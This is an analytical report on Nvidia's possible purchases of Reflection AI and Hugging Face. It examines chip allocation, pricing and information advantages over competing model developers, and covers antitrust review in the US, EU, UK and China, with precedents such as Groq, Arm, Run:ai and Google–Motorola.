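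In August, OpenAI reported that Jalapeño used power more efficiently and responded faster than Nvidia's GB300. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, cautions that OpenAI ran these tests itself and that Nvidia had already replaced the GB300 with a newer chip. The SemiAnalysis article is better evidence. OpenAI chose whom to invite to its laboratories, but SemiAnalysis ran its own tests, using several leading open-source models. Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip that SemiAnalysis had been able to test. This result also shows how free models can help Nvidia's rivals, since anyone can download the models that Jalapeño ran so well.

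For now, OpenAI intends to use Jalapeño itself. According to Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI's internal use*, the company expects to have its "hands full" with that for a long time but has left open the possibility of wider use. OpenAI plans to install the chip "at gigawatt scale", while its plan with Nvidia covers at least 10 gigawatts. Google has gone further by training Gemini on its TPUs and renting them to other developers, including Anthropic, so it already competes with Nvidia for the business of one of Nvidia's largest customers.

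### Who gets scarce chips first?

When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, a customer that waits six months longer than its competitors may release its next model six months later. Nvidia could supply Reflection first, or make customers wait if they also buy other companies' chips or design their own.

People in the industry have suspected the second kind of favouritism for years. In February 2024, Jonathan Ross, who then ran the chip startup Groq, told The Wall Street Journal that buyers feared slower deliveries if Nvidia found out they were talking to another chipmaker. Ross was selling a competing product at the time and now works for Nvidia, so his remark is weak evidence on its own. An executive at the cloud company CoreWeave also suggested in 2023 that not designing its own chips probably helped it get GPUs. Huang said on an earnings call in February 2024 that Nvidia tries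 to "allocate fairly".

The first deliveries of Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, give some support to Huang's answer. By November 2026, Nvidia was shipping it to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer. Google and Microsoft both design chips and develop models, so Nvidia clearly does not serve all such customers last. Amazon isn't on the list, but it may have ordered later. The list also doesn't include quantities, which would be needed to show whether CoreWeave and Nebius, in which Nvidia owns shares, did better than the others.

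Reflection needs so few chips that Nvidia's largest customers would hardly notice if it were supplied before them. At an illustrative $50,000 each, the 10,500 GPUs Reflection used for reinforcement learning would cost $525 million, about half of one percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the October quarter. The delay would matter more to a small developer waiting for its first 10,000 GPUs.

Early access to technical details may be worth more than early delivery. Engineers need time to adapt a model to a new chip, and Nvidia's own model builders can start while the chip is still being designed. Hiner lists this as one of the main benefits Nvidia gets from building models. If Reflection joined Nvidia, its engineers could probably do the same.

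Nvidia also helps competing developers, because its chips sell better if popular models run well on them. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Nvidia says the two companies worked together to prepare them for Nvidia's software and for free programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp. Nvidia's engineers made the models faster, although they competed directly with Nvidia's own Nemotron models. An outside developer can get this kind of help and still start months later than a team inside Nvidia.

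### Could Nvidia use its prices?

Nvidia could charge competing developers more, or punish buyers that use other chips. In August 2024, The Information reported that the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia charged customers more for networking equipment if they also bought AI chips from AMD or Intel. In response to reports about the inquiry, Nvidia said that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. An inquiry shows only that officials took the complaint seriously, and this one concerned customers that bought rival chips, not developers whose models compete with Nvidia's.

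Cheap chips for Reflection would be harder to detect. At Nvidia's usual margin, a GPU that sells for $50,000 costs Nvidia roughly $12,500. Mistral has to pay a price that includes Nvidia's profit, but Reflection could in effect get the chip at cost if Nvidia owned it.

This advantage is smaller than it looks while chips are scarce. If another customer would pay $50,000 for a GPU, Nvidia loses that sale by giving the chip to Reflection, so the chip effectively costs Nvidia $50,000. The advantage would become real if demand fell and Nvidia had unsold chips. Independent developers would probably be short of money then, while Reflection could keep training on those chips.

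### What does Nvidia know about its customers' plans?

A developer that orders chips for a new data centre shows Nvidia roughly when it will train its next model and how large that model could be. If it asks Nvidia's engineers for help, it may also have to explain the model's design. Buying through a distributor gives limited protection. Nvidia reports in its annual filing that its revenue is concentrated among a small number of "direct and indirect customers", so it evidently tracks who is behind the orders.

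Briski told Kantrowitz that Nvidia's own projects help here, because "when we talk to partners, we know what we're talking about". These conversations are useful to both sides, and developers would get worse chips without them. But what Nvidia learns from them could also help Reflection decide which abilities to work on, or whether to release a model earlier to get ahead of a competitor.

Nvidia could misuse such information without leaving much trace, since a well-timed release may also be luck. A denial would also be hard to check, because outsiders cannot see who at Nvidia reads the information. Nvidia could reduce suspicion by keeping the staff who handle orders strictly separate from those who build models, and letting an outside auditor confirm the separation. The problem already exists because of Nemotron, and it would grow if Nvidia also owned Reflection and Hugging Face's download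 records.

### Do Nvidia's free models undercut paid ones?

Nvidia gives away models that others charge for. Nemotron models had more than 45 million downloads from Hugging Face by March 2026, according to Briski. That figure overstates their popularity, since automated systems often download the same model repeatedly.

Nvidia's executives say the company wants more AI in the world and doesn't need to win. "We're not trying to control AI. We're trying to grow it," Bryan Catanzaro, its vice president of applied deep learning research, told Hiner. Briski called the model "the byproduct" and said it was not core to Nvidia's business. She was explaining Nvidia's openness, but a company that depends on selling models may not find this reassuring, because a competitor that doesn't depend on selling them can give them away indefinitely.

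The effect on OpenAI and Anthropic is probably small at present. Businesses can already download Chinese models that are better than Beam or Nemotron, so one more free model hardly changes what they will pay for Claude. But some banks and government departments avoid Chinese models. If Nvidia gave them a strong American model and the engineers to install it, the closed developers might have to lower their prices. Amazon and Meta, which buy Nvidia's chips, also offer these organizations free American models, so Nvidia would be adding to existing pressure on prices.

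### The smaller open-weight developers

Competition from Nvidia would threaten Mistral, Thinking Machines and Cohere more than the giants. The three have no chips of their own and, like Reflection, they sell models that businesses can adapt and run themselves. Nvidia owns shares in all three.

Thinking Machines has some protection from its supply deal with Nvidia. But the companies have not published the delivery schedule, and a multi-year contract can leave a lot undecided about which customers get which chips and when. Mistral and Cohere have no known agreement of this kind.

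Members of the Nemotron Coalition also share more with Nvidia than ordinary customers do, and their joint model is to be trained on Nvidia's cloud service, according to Nvidia (2026). Mistral is already in an awkward position, because Nemotron 4 will be free and may take customers from Mistral's own models. Mistral presumably decided that the computing power and the partnership were worth that risk, but it might want to renegotiate if Nvidia owned Reflection.

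Fundraising could be the biggest problem. These companies need new money every year or two, and investors may hesitate to back a startup whose chip supplier owns a direct competitor and gives that competitor's product away. Nvidia could also hurt a developer without doing anything improper if it stayed out of the developer's next funding round, because other investors would wonder what Nvidia knew.

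Nvidia's record with these companies is good so far. In 2026 it put more money into Thinking Machines and Mistral, even though it already owned part of Reflection and was improving Nemotron. An investor with minority stakes in several competitors profits if any of them succeeds. But if it fully owned one of them, it would get all of that company's profit and only a small part of the others', so it would have a much stronger reason to favour that company.

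The smaller developers have some defenses. Mistral's largest outside backers include ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories. Many of Mistral's European customers want to depend less on American suppliers, so they would have little reason to switch to a model that Nvidia owned. Thinking Machines could ask Google, whose cloud it reportedly uses, for TPUs. A developer without these advantages would have to hope that Nvidia values having many customers more than Reflection.

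### What holds Nvidia back?

Reflection is worth very little to Nvidia compared with the customers it might offend. Hyperscalers spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the October quarter. If they moved 1% of that to other chips, Nvidia would lose about $600 million of revenue and $450 million of gross profit in three months. FutureSearch's most optimistic figure for Reflection's annual revenue is $380 million.

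The giants can carry out such a threat because most of them have an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Google, Amazon and now OpenAI can run a good part of their inference on their own. A customer that distrusts Nvidia can also make its next chip project bigger without cancelling any current orders. Nvidia would then see the lost sales two or three years later, when it was too late to repair the relationship.

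But offending a single customer would hurt Nvidia less than it would have a year ago. Hyperscalers accounted for 69% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025 and 56% a year later, according to Nvidia's quarterly figures, while sales to its other data centre customers almost tripled. Nvidia's dependence on its largest buyers has eased since the year to July 2025, when the combined share of its two largest direct customers jumped from 25% to 39%, according to Fortune (2025). Huang made a similar point in August 2026, when Nvidia quoted him as saying that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier and that several were now growing in parallel.

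The chip shortage further weakens the customers' threat. If Microsoft cancels an order, another company will probably take the chips at the same price. This will change if supply catches up with demand. Nvidia has made $390 billion of commitments to its own suppliers on the assumption that customers will keep buying, so it has good reason to stay on friendly terms even with customers it could safely annoy today.

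Hiner adds that a few powerful buyers could force Nvidia to lower its prices, but they have had little success so far. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the quarter to January 2027, though that may reflect higher costs rather than pressure from customers.

Nvidia has already backed away from one conflict with its customers. In 2023 it launched a rental service, DGX Cloud, which competed with the cloud companies that buy its chips. The Information reported that by September 2025 Nvidia had scaled the service back and was using most of the capacity for its own researchers. Weak sales may have mattered as much as concern about upsetting customers.

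### What holds the customers back?

A customer that wants to leave Nvidia first has to replace Nvidia's software. Programmers have used CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, since 2007, and it had been downloaded more than 450 million times by August 2025. When a model performs an operation such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, it calls a short program tuned for a particular chip. A typical AI system relies on hundreds of these programs. Each needs a replacement on a different chip, and a poor one can slow the whole model.

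OpenAI can afford this work because it runs a few models on an enormous scale. If 50 engineers spend a year making one model 10% cheaper to run, the savings easily cover their salaries. But cloud customers bring thousands of different programs, most written for Nvidia's chips, so Amazon and Google have to keep buying GPUs for them even if they use their own chips for everything they develop themselves.

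Training is harder to move off Nvidia's chips than inference. Jalapeño does not train models, so OpenAI still needs GPUs or a similar chip for training. Microsoft has its own Maia chips but trained MAI-Thinking-1 on Nvidia's. Google, which has been designing TPUs for more than a decade, is the main exception among the seven.

Customers that design their own chips also need somebody to manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's processors and most of the custom ones, and all of these chips need advanced memory from the same few suppliers. Nvidia's large advance orders secure its supply and can leave less for others. A customer with an excellent design may still have to buy GPUs for several years because it cannot get enough of its own chips.

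Nvidia and these customers therefore depend on each other for now. The customers' position should improve as they gain experience with their own chips, so Nvidia is freer to compete with them today than it is likely to be in 2030.

### What happened when Google bought Motorola?

Google faced a similar conflict in August 2011, when it agreed to buy the phone maker Motorola Mobility for $12.5 billion, close to what Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face. Google gave its Android operating system to Samsung, HTC, LG and other phone makers, and the purchase would make it the owner of one of their competitors. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, promised that Android would stay open and that Google would run Motorola as a separate business. He said Google was buying Motorola mainly for its large collection of patents, to defend Android against lawsuits from Apple and Microsoft.

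Google largely kept its promise. While it owned Motorola, it chose LG, Asus and Samsung to build its own-brand Nexus devices. Samsung still worked on another operating system, Tizen, as a precaution, but Tizen phones never sold well and Samsung stayed with Android. Motorola lost money, and in January 2014 Google agreed to sell the phone business to Lenovo for about $2.9 billion, keeping most of the patents. Days earlier, Google had signed a ten-year patent agreement with Samsung.

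Google later tried again on a smaller scale, launching its Pixel phones in 2016. The next year it agreed to pay HTC $1.1 billion for about 2,000 staff and a non-exclusive licence to HTC's technology, a deal much like the acqui-hire that Nvidia reportedly considered for Reflection. Samsung and the other phone makers kept using Android. They could accept a supplier that competed with them as long as its phones sold in modest numbers and they had no good alternative to its software.

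The comparison with Android is useful but limited. Phone makers had no good substitute for Android, whereas Google and Amazon already have working substitutes for many of Nvidia's chips. The two companies also have a stronger reason to use substitutes, because GPUs are very expensive and Android was free. Google could supply Android to every phone maker at once, but Nvidia has to decide who gets its chips first, which gives its customers a reason for suspicion that Samsung never had.

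On the other hand, phones were HTC's whole business, while a free coding model competes with only a small part of what Amazon or Microsoft sells. Such large companies would have much less reason to object to Reflection than HTC had to object to Motorola. Mistral and Thinking Machines are closer to HTC's position.

Google's experience also suggests that Nvidia would struggle to gain much from owning Reflection without alarming its other customers. Google reassured Samsung by giving Motorola no special treatment, and Motorola then gained little from having a rich owner. If Nvidia treated Reflection like any other customer, its $25 billion would buy little that a minority stake does not already provide. Giving Reflection the first chips and the earliest technical details would make the purchase worth more, but it would also give the other customers good reason to speed up their own chip projects.

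## Could competition authorities block or reshape these deals?

US authorities could sue to stop Nvidia from buying Hugging Face or Reflection, and Nvidia has to notify them before it completes a purchase of that size. If Nvidia instead hired Reflection's staff and licensed its technology, it could probably do so without notifying them first. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal this way to avoid a review.

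### How does US merger review work?

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the work, and one of them takes charge of each deal. A review has up to four steps:

1. The companies work out whether they have to notify the agencies. In 2026, the basic threshold is $133.9 million, measured by the value of the shares or assets the buyer would hold afterwards. Up to $535.5 million, the companies' own size also matters. Above that, it doesn't.
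2. Both companies file papers and wait 30 days before completing the deal.
3. If the agency wants to know more, it sends a "second request" for internal documents and data. The companies often need months to answer, and then usually have to wait another 30 days.
4. The agency lets the deal proceed, negotiates changes or asks a federal judge to block it.

The judge applies the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids purchases whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The agency has to show that harm is likely, but doesn't have to wait for it to happen.

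Buying a small part of a company can also require a filing. Nvidia filed in 2025 for its $5 billion investment in Intel, although it bought less than 5% of the shares. An exemption covers holdings of up to 10%, but only if the buyer is a passive investor with no plans to influence the business.

### Why does it matter whether the target is a rival or a partner?

When a company buys a direct rival, customers lose a choice immediately. Under their 2023 guidelines, the two agencies presume harm if the merged company would have more than 30% of a market and the deal would make that market noticeably more concentrated.

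Nvidia and Reflection are direct rivals in open-weight models, but neither has a strong position. Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection's Beam trail the best Chinese models, and Amazon and Meta publish American alternatives. An agency could try to define a narrower market, such as American open-weight models for government use, but it would still have to explain how a merger would raise prices when both companies release their models for free.

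Purchases of suppliers, customers and partners are called vertical mergers. They leave the number of competitors unchanged, so the agency has to show that the merged company could hurt its rivals through something they need, and that it would profit from doing so. Nvidia clearly could hurt other model developers, because most of them train on its chips. It is less clear that it would profit. A company that refuses to supply a customer normally loses the sale, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell them to another buyer. It would therefore lose little, but it would also gain little, because Reflection has hardly any revenue and a developer short of chips might lose its customers to a developer other than Reflection.

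Vertical mergers can also reduce costs, which makes them harder to challenge. The Justice Department failed to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, and the FTC failed to stop Microsoft from buying the games company Activision in 2023.

### What did Arm and Run:ai turn on?

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for $40 billion. Arm is a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to most of the chip industry, and Nvidia promised to keep licensing them to everyone. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could restrict its competitors' access to Arm's designs and would learn their confidential plans. The UK and EU authorities had also opened in-depth investigations. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, before any court had ruled on the FTC's argument.

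Run:ai, an Israeli company, makes software that divides up work among GPUs. Nvidia agreed to buy it in 2024, reportedly for about $700 million, and the European Commission cleared the purchase that December without conditions. The Commission thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for data centre GPUs. But it found that Run:ai's competitors could keep their software compatible with Nvidia's chips, and that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai.

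Hugging Face resembles Arm because Nvidia's competitors rely on it and trust it to treat them equally. But the resemblance is limited, because anyone may copy most of the models on Hugging Face to another site, while a chipmaker that lost its Arm licence could not legally copy the designs. Reflection is much more like Run:ai, since it has few customers and they could easily use another model.

Arm stayed independent, but the FTC is now reportedly investigating it for using its control over processor designs while competing in data centre chips, according to Bologa (2026) in *AI Antitrust*. The FTC had feared much the same behaviour from Nvidia if it acquired Arm.

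### Why can an acqui-hire escape notification?

The US filing rules cover purchases of shares and assets, but not hiring. An exclusive licence usually counts as an asset purchase, because the seller can no longer use the technology or license it to others, but a non-exclusive licence usually does not. A company can therefore pay billions of dollars for a non-exclusive licence and hire most of a startup's engineers without having to file.

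US antitrust agencies can challenge a deal under the Clayton Act whether or not the companies had to notify them of it, and they can sue years after it closes. They can also sue under the Sherman Act, which covers attempts to monopolize a market and agreements that restrain trade. The agencies can ignore a deal's formal structure if the companies chose it to avoid notification.

The penalties for not filing are small for a company like Nvidia. The maximum is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year would cost less than $20 million. An order to undo the deal would be much more serious, but it is hard to carry out because a court can't make engineers return to their old employer.

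Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI startup, is the best-known earlier example. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection stayed in business but shifted its focus from its chatbot, Pi, to selling AI services to companies.

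The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger under British law, because a team with its know-how can count as part of a business even if the company's shares never change hands. It then cleared the deal because Pi had very few UK users and Inflection was not a strong competitor, but it had established that it could review such deals. Germany's competition authority also considered the deal a merger, but lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

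### The Groq deal

Groq designed chips for inference and sold access to them through its own cloud service. On 24 December 2025, it announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Jonathan Ross, the founder and chief executive, and Sunny Madra, the president, moved to Nvidia with other staff. Axios reported at the time that about 90% of Groq's employees would join Nvidia.

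Early press reports and Stan put the price at about $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Even the lower figure is about 2.5 times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued the whole company three months earlier. That is a high price for a non-exclusive licence. It makes more sense if Nvidia was paying for the team and for the end of Groq as a serious competitor, although Nvidia may also have valued getting the technology quickly.

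Groq still exists. Its finance chief, Simon Edwards, became chief executive, and it kept its cloud service. Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* describes the company as operating independently. But it no longer has the people who designed its chips, and Nvidia now sells processors based on its technology.

The New York Times reported on 9 September 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured its deal with Groq to avoid antitrust scrutiny. The department had opened its inquiry soon after the deal was announced and had since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. An Nvidia spokesperson said the Groq story was "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

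Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that this reply defends the result without addressing why Nvidia chose the structure. She expects the case to be hard to prove because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control of a company, and she reports that an order to undo the deal is considered unlikely. Her point about control matters less than it may seem, because the Clayton Act also covers purchases of part of a company's assets. The department could argue that the team and technology together were such assets, though US courts have hardly tested that argument.

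By late October, the department was also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍. This may be the more dangerous question for Nvidia, because the department could bring a case over such a practice without having to prove that the Groq deal was a merger. The article also stresses that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and need not lead to a lawsuit.

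### Where does the Hugging Face purchase stand?

The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan. These questions are part of a wider inquiry that began under President Biden and also covers Nvidia's investments, its purchases of Run:ai and SchedMD, and whether it has pressured customers.

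On 29 October, 方 (2026) wrote in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* that the Justice Department had not publicly issued a second request, and concluded that it was still only gathering information. That conclusion is weak because the agencies don't normally announce second requests. Officials were still asking questions eight weeks after the deal was announced, so the review has probably gone beyond a routine first look, unless the companies filed late.

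The department's public statement was more favorable to Nvidia. The department declined to comment on the deal but said it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. This may mean officials would rather negotiate conditions than sue, but one sentence from a press office is weak evidence.

The European Commission can normally review a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of annual revenue in the EU, as Bologa explains. Hugging Face has about $150 million worldwide, so it falls below this threshold. Run:ai was also too small, but Italy's competition authority, which can call in some smaller deals, asked the Commission to take the case. Nvidia appealed against the Commission's decision to accept, and an EU court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

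Nvidia completed the Run:ai purchase long ago, but if it wins the case, the Commission may be unable to take over a review of Hugging Face in the same way. The Commission could still use the EU's rules against abuse of a dominant position. A 2023 judgment by the EU's highest court allows authorities to apply those rules to a completed purchase that was too small for merger review.

European regulators are already examining Nvidia's promise to keep the site neutral, according to Bologa. Ten civil society organizations have also asked them to investigate the purchase, arguing that Europe might become less dependent on foreign models but more dependent on Nvidia's chips. Bologa also writes that Nvidia is seeking exclusive arrangements that would tie the site to its products. She gives no example, and such arrangements would contradict Nvidia's promise.

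France has a separate investigation into Nvidia, which began before the Hugging Face deal. The head of the French authority said in July that the investigation was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). A finding that Nvidia had abused its position would not block the purchase, but it would make Nvidia's voluntary promises harder to accept.

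Official activity has been reported in the US and the EU, but the UK and China could also step in. UK companies don't have to notify mergers, and the CMA chooses which ones to examine. Since January 2025, it has been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of a UK market and more than £350 million of UK revenue, and the other has some connection to the UK. Nvidia almost certainly meets those thresholds with its GPUs, and developers in the UK use Hugging Face. But the CMA has said it may leave global deals to other authorities if their remedies would also protect UK customers.

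China normally requires a filing only if at least two of the companies each have 800 million yuan of revenue there. Hugging Face would meet that threshold only if it earned roughly three-quarters of its income in China, where people have trouble reaching its site. The Chinese authority can still review deals below the threshold, and it has a dispute with Nvidia over an earlier deal. It approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated Chinese antitrust law and the conditions of that approval.

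None of the reports on Hugging Face mentions specific conditions from any authority. The obvious conditions would make Nvidia's promises legally binding and let an outside monitor inspect how Hugging Face ranks models and how quickly its engineers support other companies' chips.

### What would each kind of Reflection deal face?

| Form of deal | US notification | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the whole company | Required | Review before closing, possibly for a year or more |
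| Hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence | Probably not required | Investigation afterwards, as with Groq |
| Buying more shares | Probably required | Short review if Nvidia gets little influence |
| Supplying compute | Not required | Rules against tying and exclusive contracts |

At Reflection's last valuation, a full purchase would be more than 200 times the basic US threshold for merger notification. Reflection would have to keep paying its compute bills during the review, perhaps for a year. Nvidia could lend it money but could not control its decisions until the agencies finished. Engineers might also leave while the company's future was uncertain.

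An acqui-hire would avoid that wait, but Nvidia would be repeating a structure that is already under investigation. Under the US rule on avoidance, the outcome of a case could depend on whether avoiding review was the purpose of the deal or only an effect. Constantin describes an effect, writing that this route "could avoid a lengthy regulatory review". Kitson (2026), in *Nvidia may be negotiating the full acquisition of start-up Reflection AI*, describes a purpose, writing that the companies are reportedly considering it "in order to potentially bypass lengthy supervisory procedures". Both articles summarize the same Financial Times report, so Kitson's stronger wording is not independent evidence of Nvidia's motives. But internal Nvidia emails that gave the same reason could be very damaging.

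The CMA could also treat the deal as a merger, as it did with Inflection. Reflection has been recruiting in London, which may be enough of a UK connection. If Nvidia also bought shares in the deal, as it is doing with Poolside, the share purchase might require a US filing even if the licence did not.

Whether an ordinary investment could qualify for the exemption for passive investors depends partly on the size of Nvidia's present stake, because the exemption is unavailable above 10%. If Nvidia put another $800 million into new shares at a valuation of $27.5 billion, it would own either just under 10% or nearly 12% of Reflection, depending on which estimate of its current holding is right. Even below 10%, it might not qualify, because it works closely with Reflection and publishes competing models. US law also restricts competitors from sharing directors, so a board seat could create a legal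 problem. Still, the agencies would have much less reason to oppose a 12% stake than a purchase of the whole company.

A supply contract would not be a merger unless Reflection paid for the chips in shares. The agencies could object to a clause that stopped Reflection from using other companies' chips, but they would probably have to show that it shut rival chipmakers out of a significant part of the market. One startup's orders are unlikely to be enough.

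### What remedies might answer the concerns?

Authorities usually prefer to make the buyer sell something, because a sale needs no supervision afterwards. Nvidia could sell its stakes in Mistral, Thinking Machines and Cohere, so that it would not own Reflection while holding shares in several of Reflection's competitors. The sales would cost Nvidia little, but they would take a rich investor away from companies that need one.

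The other remedies are rules about behaviour. Nvidia could agree to supply Reflection on the same terms as other developers and to keep customers' orders secret from its model builders. It could promise to publish Reflection's models under a permissive licence for a fixed number of years, in a format that runs on any chip. Publication would be easy to check, since anyone could download the files. Fair supply would be much harder, because two customers rarely order the same chips for the same date, and Nvidia could nearly always give a technical reason for serving one first.

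The Mellanox dispute shows another problem with such rules, which is that a company can accept them in good faith and later be unable to follow them. US export controls stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, regardless of what it had promised the Chinese authority in 2020.

### Would a purchase strengthen or weaken competition?

The case for a purchase is that Reflection's finances are weak, and with Nvidia's money Reflection could train larger models and put more pressure on OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. It could also give customers who avoid Chinese models a better free alternative, which the Trump administration reportedly wants. On this view, the purchase would add a strong competitor to a market where closed developers earn most of the income.

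US law has a defence for buying a failing company, but the company must be unable to pay its debts or reorganize, and it must have looked seriously for a buyer that would harm competition less. Reflection could hardly meet these conditions at a valuation of $27.5 billion. Its finances would have to be much worse, and by then many of its engineers might have left.

Nvidia could argue that a merger's benefits outweigh its harm, but the agencies count only benefits that could not be achieved without it. This weakens Nvidia's case, because it already helps Reflection without owning it. Nvidia would have to show that ownership gives customers something an investment contract could not, such as a firm commitment to keep publishing weights.

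Opponents can argue that a purchase would hurt competition by ending the possibility that Reflection might one day choose other chips or sell itself to a company that makes them. They can also point to the whole series of deals, which would leave Nvidia owning a leading developer of American open models and the main site that distributes such models, while making most of the chips that run them. The 2023 guidelines allow the agencies to consider a series of purchases together. Bologa quotes a warning from Gail Slater, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, that AI could raise "nearly every classic antitrust issue" in a single ecosystem. Her example is a cloud company that favours its own AI products, so her concern applies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least as much as to Nvidia.

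The objections to the Hugging Face purchase are stronger than those to a purchase of Reflection, because Nvidia's competitors depend on the site and have no close substitute. If Nvidia bought Reflection, customers could still choose among many other free models, including better ones. To block that purchase, an agency would have to rely mostly on the argument that Nvidia might use its chips to favour Reflection's models, which Nvidia can already do for its own Nemotron models.
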